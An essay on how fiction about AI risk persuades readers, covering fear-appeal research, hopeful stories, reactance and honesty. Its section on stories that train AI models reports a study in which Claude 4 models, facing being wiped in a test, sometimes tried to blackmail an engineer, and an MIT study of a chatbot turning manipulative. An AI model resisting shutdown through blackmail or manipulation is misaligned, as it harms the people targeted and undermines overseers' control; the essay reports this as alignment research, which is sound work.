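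An afterword that separates fact from invention may not help much either, since warnings after reading have failed. A factual note at the front might work better. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* found that people were less likely to pick up errors if they had studied the right answers a few minutes before. But a novel can take a week to read, so the protection may not last. The safest course for an author is to get the background right and invent only things that readers will recognize as inventions.

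### Fear without a remedy

A frightened person can try to deal with the danger or just with the fear. According to the standard theory, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes, people who think they can do something about a threat tend to look for information and act, while those who think they can't are more likely to avoid the subject, play down the danger or reject the message. This is a problem for fiction about superintelligence, since few readers know of anything they could do about it. Some readers of climate fiction have reported the same helplessness.

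The evidence that fear backfires is weaker than the theory suggests. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles on frightening messages, covering 27,372 people. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. With a shift of that size, about 61 in 100 people who got the message would score above the comparison group's average. Messages worked better if they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could take it. Messages without this assurance had less effect but didn't backfire, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

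Trippenbach and colleagues used terror management theory to argue that talk of extinction makes people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of that theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found no support for any of them. The predictions were fairly specific, so their failure doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason to doubt that warnings have to avoid mentioning death.

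In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages had more effect if they said that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference.

In 19 of the comparisons, researchers deliberately varied the assurance in frightening messages. Messages with assurance did better by 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect. But some of the comparison messages described the action as difficult or ineffective, which probably widened the gap. Oddly, in the main analysis, messages with both kinds of assurance did no better than messages with neither.

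The two reviews aren't independent, because they share many studies and Albarracín worked on both. They also mostly concern health, where the recommended action is often simple, such as getting a vaccine. Changing what people say is easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behavior. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus didn't affect how many people got vaccinated.

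The messages in these studies nearly always recommend an action, even when they don't say whether that action would work. A novel in which AI kills everyone and nobody could have prevented it recommends no action, so the finding that fear doesn't backfire may not apply to it.

A novelist could show people doing something that helps, such as negotiating a treaty and inspecting each other's data centers. This fits the Oxford study, in which people's support for regulating AI seemed to depend heavily on whether they thought regulation would work. But nobody knows whether a treaty on superintelligence would hold, whereas vaccines have been tested. A novelist who invents a reliable remedy could leave readers with another false belief, so it is better to show a plan that might work, along with its weaknesses.

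### Are hopeful stories better?

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, also wants people to imagine AI turning out well. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Scientific American, and she thinks people also can't work towards a good future they can't imagine. The Budapest students, for example, were much vaguer about good futures than about bad ones.

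The institute's Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to supply those details. One team imagined digital nations that don't depend on territory, and another imagined AI making society more inclusive. Javorsky says such worlds raise questions about what would give people meaning and ambition if everyone had plenty and growth no longer depended on human labor. In a script from the institute's television contest, AI moves manufacturing and heavy infrastructure off the planet, letting Earth's ecosystems recover.

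The main objection is that hopeful stories could make people complacent. A reader who enjoys a story about an AI that shares goods fairly may take it for granted that a powerful AI would be fair, which alignment researchers don't yet know how to ensure. In the experiment with pictures of film robots, support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly robots and read an optimistic text. That result would please an AI company but worry someone who wants people to be cautious. The research on fear also suggests that a story with no danger in it gives people less reason to act.

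Both sides have a point, and it matters where the hopeful story begins. A story that begins after somebody has solved alignment shows readers a pleasant future but not how to reach it. Showing people narrowly averting a serious danger gives readers a reason to worry and an idea of something that might help. *AI 2040* attempts this with its deal between the United States and China. The institute was also preparing maps of possible futures, with the decisions that lead to each, for writers to turn into stories. These maps could be more useful than the finished utopias.

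### When readers feel preached at

People often resist when they feel pushed towards a conclusion, even one they might have reached by themselves. Psychologists call this reactance, and it comes from wanting to protect one's freedom to decide. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, describes reactance as one way people avoid dealing with a frightening message.

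Readers usually think of fewer objections to a story than to a lecture, but an obvious message removes this advantage by shifting their attention from the plot to the author's intentions.

Suppose an engineer in a novel explains over lunch why an AI would resist being switched off, while a colleague asks helpful questions. The point may be correct, but readers can tell that the conversation is for their benefit. *Red Heart* does better in the scene with Bai's embarrassing secret, because nobody has to explain what is unpleasant about a perfectly obedient machine. When a Harvard professor persuaded television writers to include designated drivers in drinking scenes, they were similarly subtle and just had the characters choose a driver before the story moved on.

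A commenter on Harms's essay makes the same point about propaganda. The commenter finds Soviet and Chinese propaganda films terrible, or cheesy at best, and thinks American films won more sympathy by leaving their view of the world unstated. The commenter also says many people find *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* too didactic. That novel still brought a lot of people to LessWrong, so preaching doesn't always ruin a story, though it may limit the audience to people who enjoy being taught. People also rarely call a story didactic if they absorb its message without noticing, so we recognize only the clumsy attempts.

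Avoiding preachiness can conflict with the other remedies. An author who points out an uncertain claim, or shows readers an action that would help, also makes the book's purpose more obvious. An author can avoid this by putting the explanation in an afterword or on a website instead of in the story. An afterword may be a poor way to correct false information, but it can tell interested readers what to do next.

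### Stories that train AI models

Stories about AI may also affect AI itself. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, including fiction about machines that turn on people. A model learns to predict how text continues, so it could learn from such stories that an AI facing shutdown is likely to fight back. If someone then puts the model in a similar situation, it might act as the AI in those stories did and resist being shut down.

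Users' expectations may also affect how a chatbot behaves during a conversation. Scientific American describes an MIT study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop that led it to behave that way.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one of the company's tests, a model reads emails showing that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him. The researchers attributed this largely to the models' safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and hadn't covered cases where a model acts on its own. They concluded that the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, and so treated the test as the start of a dramatic story. In a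 similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then had an AI model write stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these stories, and it misbehaved less often in the tests, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

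That drop doesn't show how much the stories contributed. But in another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the AI characters' reasoning as well as their actions. For example, the characters set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations.

This evidence doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say that models "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction, but stories about well-behaved AI could improve a model's behavior even if something else had made it bad. A direct test would train two models on the same text, but leave stories about hostile AI out of one model's training. The researchers also don't know which features of their stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. They ran most of the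 experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out misbehavior in situations they didn't test.

Stories weren't the most efficient method either. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

This research gives novelists little reason to stop writing about hostile machines. The researchers trained their models on thousands of stories written for the purpose, whereas one published novel is a tiny part of a model's original training text. That text also includes serious warnings about misaligned AI, which people may need to read. A company can add thousands of stories about well-behaved AI much more easily than the world's novelists can stop writing about badly behaved AI.

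### Is it honest to persuade people with a story?

The objection to persuading people through fiction is that stories change minds without giving good reasons, since invented events aren't evidence. Readers who are absorbed in a story check its claims less, and Marsh's experiments suggest that they can pick up a false fact and come to believe they always knew it. People can't easily reconsider a belief if they don't remember where it came from. As Harms admits, most of fiction's advantages also help to spread falsehoods, and an author's sincerity isn't a sufficient safeguard, because people who are wrong are often sincere.

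The case for using fiction is that a novel is openly presented as invented, and people choose to read it. Fiction can also convey what an argument can't, since someone may accept that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still be unable to picture what that would mean. Harms quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nonfiction conveys facts and fiction conveys experiences. One commenter on his essay cites the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that stories about women and slaves had led privileged people to see them as people who matter. It would be strange to call *Uncle Tom's Cabin* dishonest for doing this. If careful writers avoid the subject, people will still get their ideas about AI from less careful writers' stories.

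The defense is convincing when a story changes what people can imagine or care about, but much weaker when it changes how likely they think something is. Readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* could confirm that slavery existed and was cruel, but nobody can look up what a superintelligence would do. A novelist who adds details because the conjunction fallacy will make a disaster seem more probable to readers is exploiting a mistake in their reasoning. That isn't true of a novelist who adds the same details to help readers follow what might happen, although the effect could be identical.

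Besides meaning well, an honest author should believe the premise is possible, get the checkable facts right, and tell readers where to find the argument and the best objections to it. The author should also be willing to tell readers how the book is meant to influence them, as Harms did in his essay.
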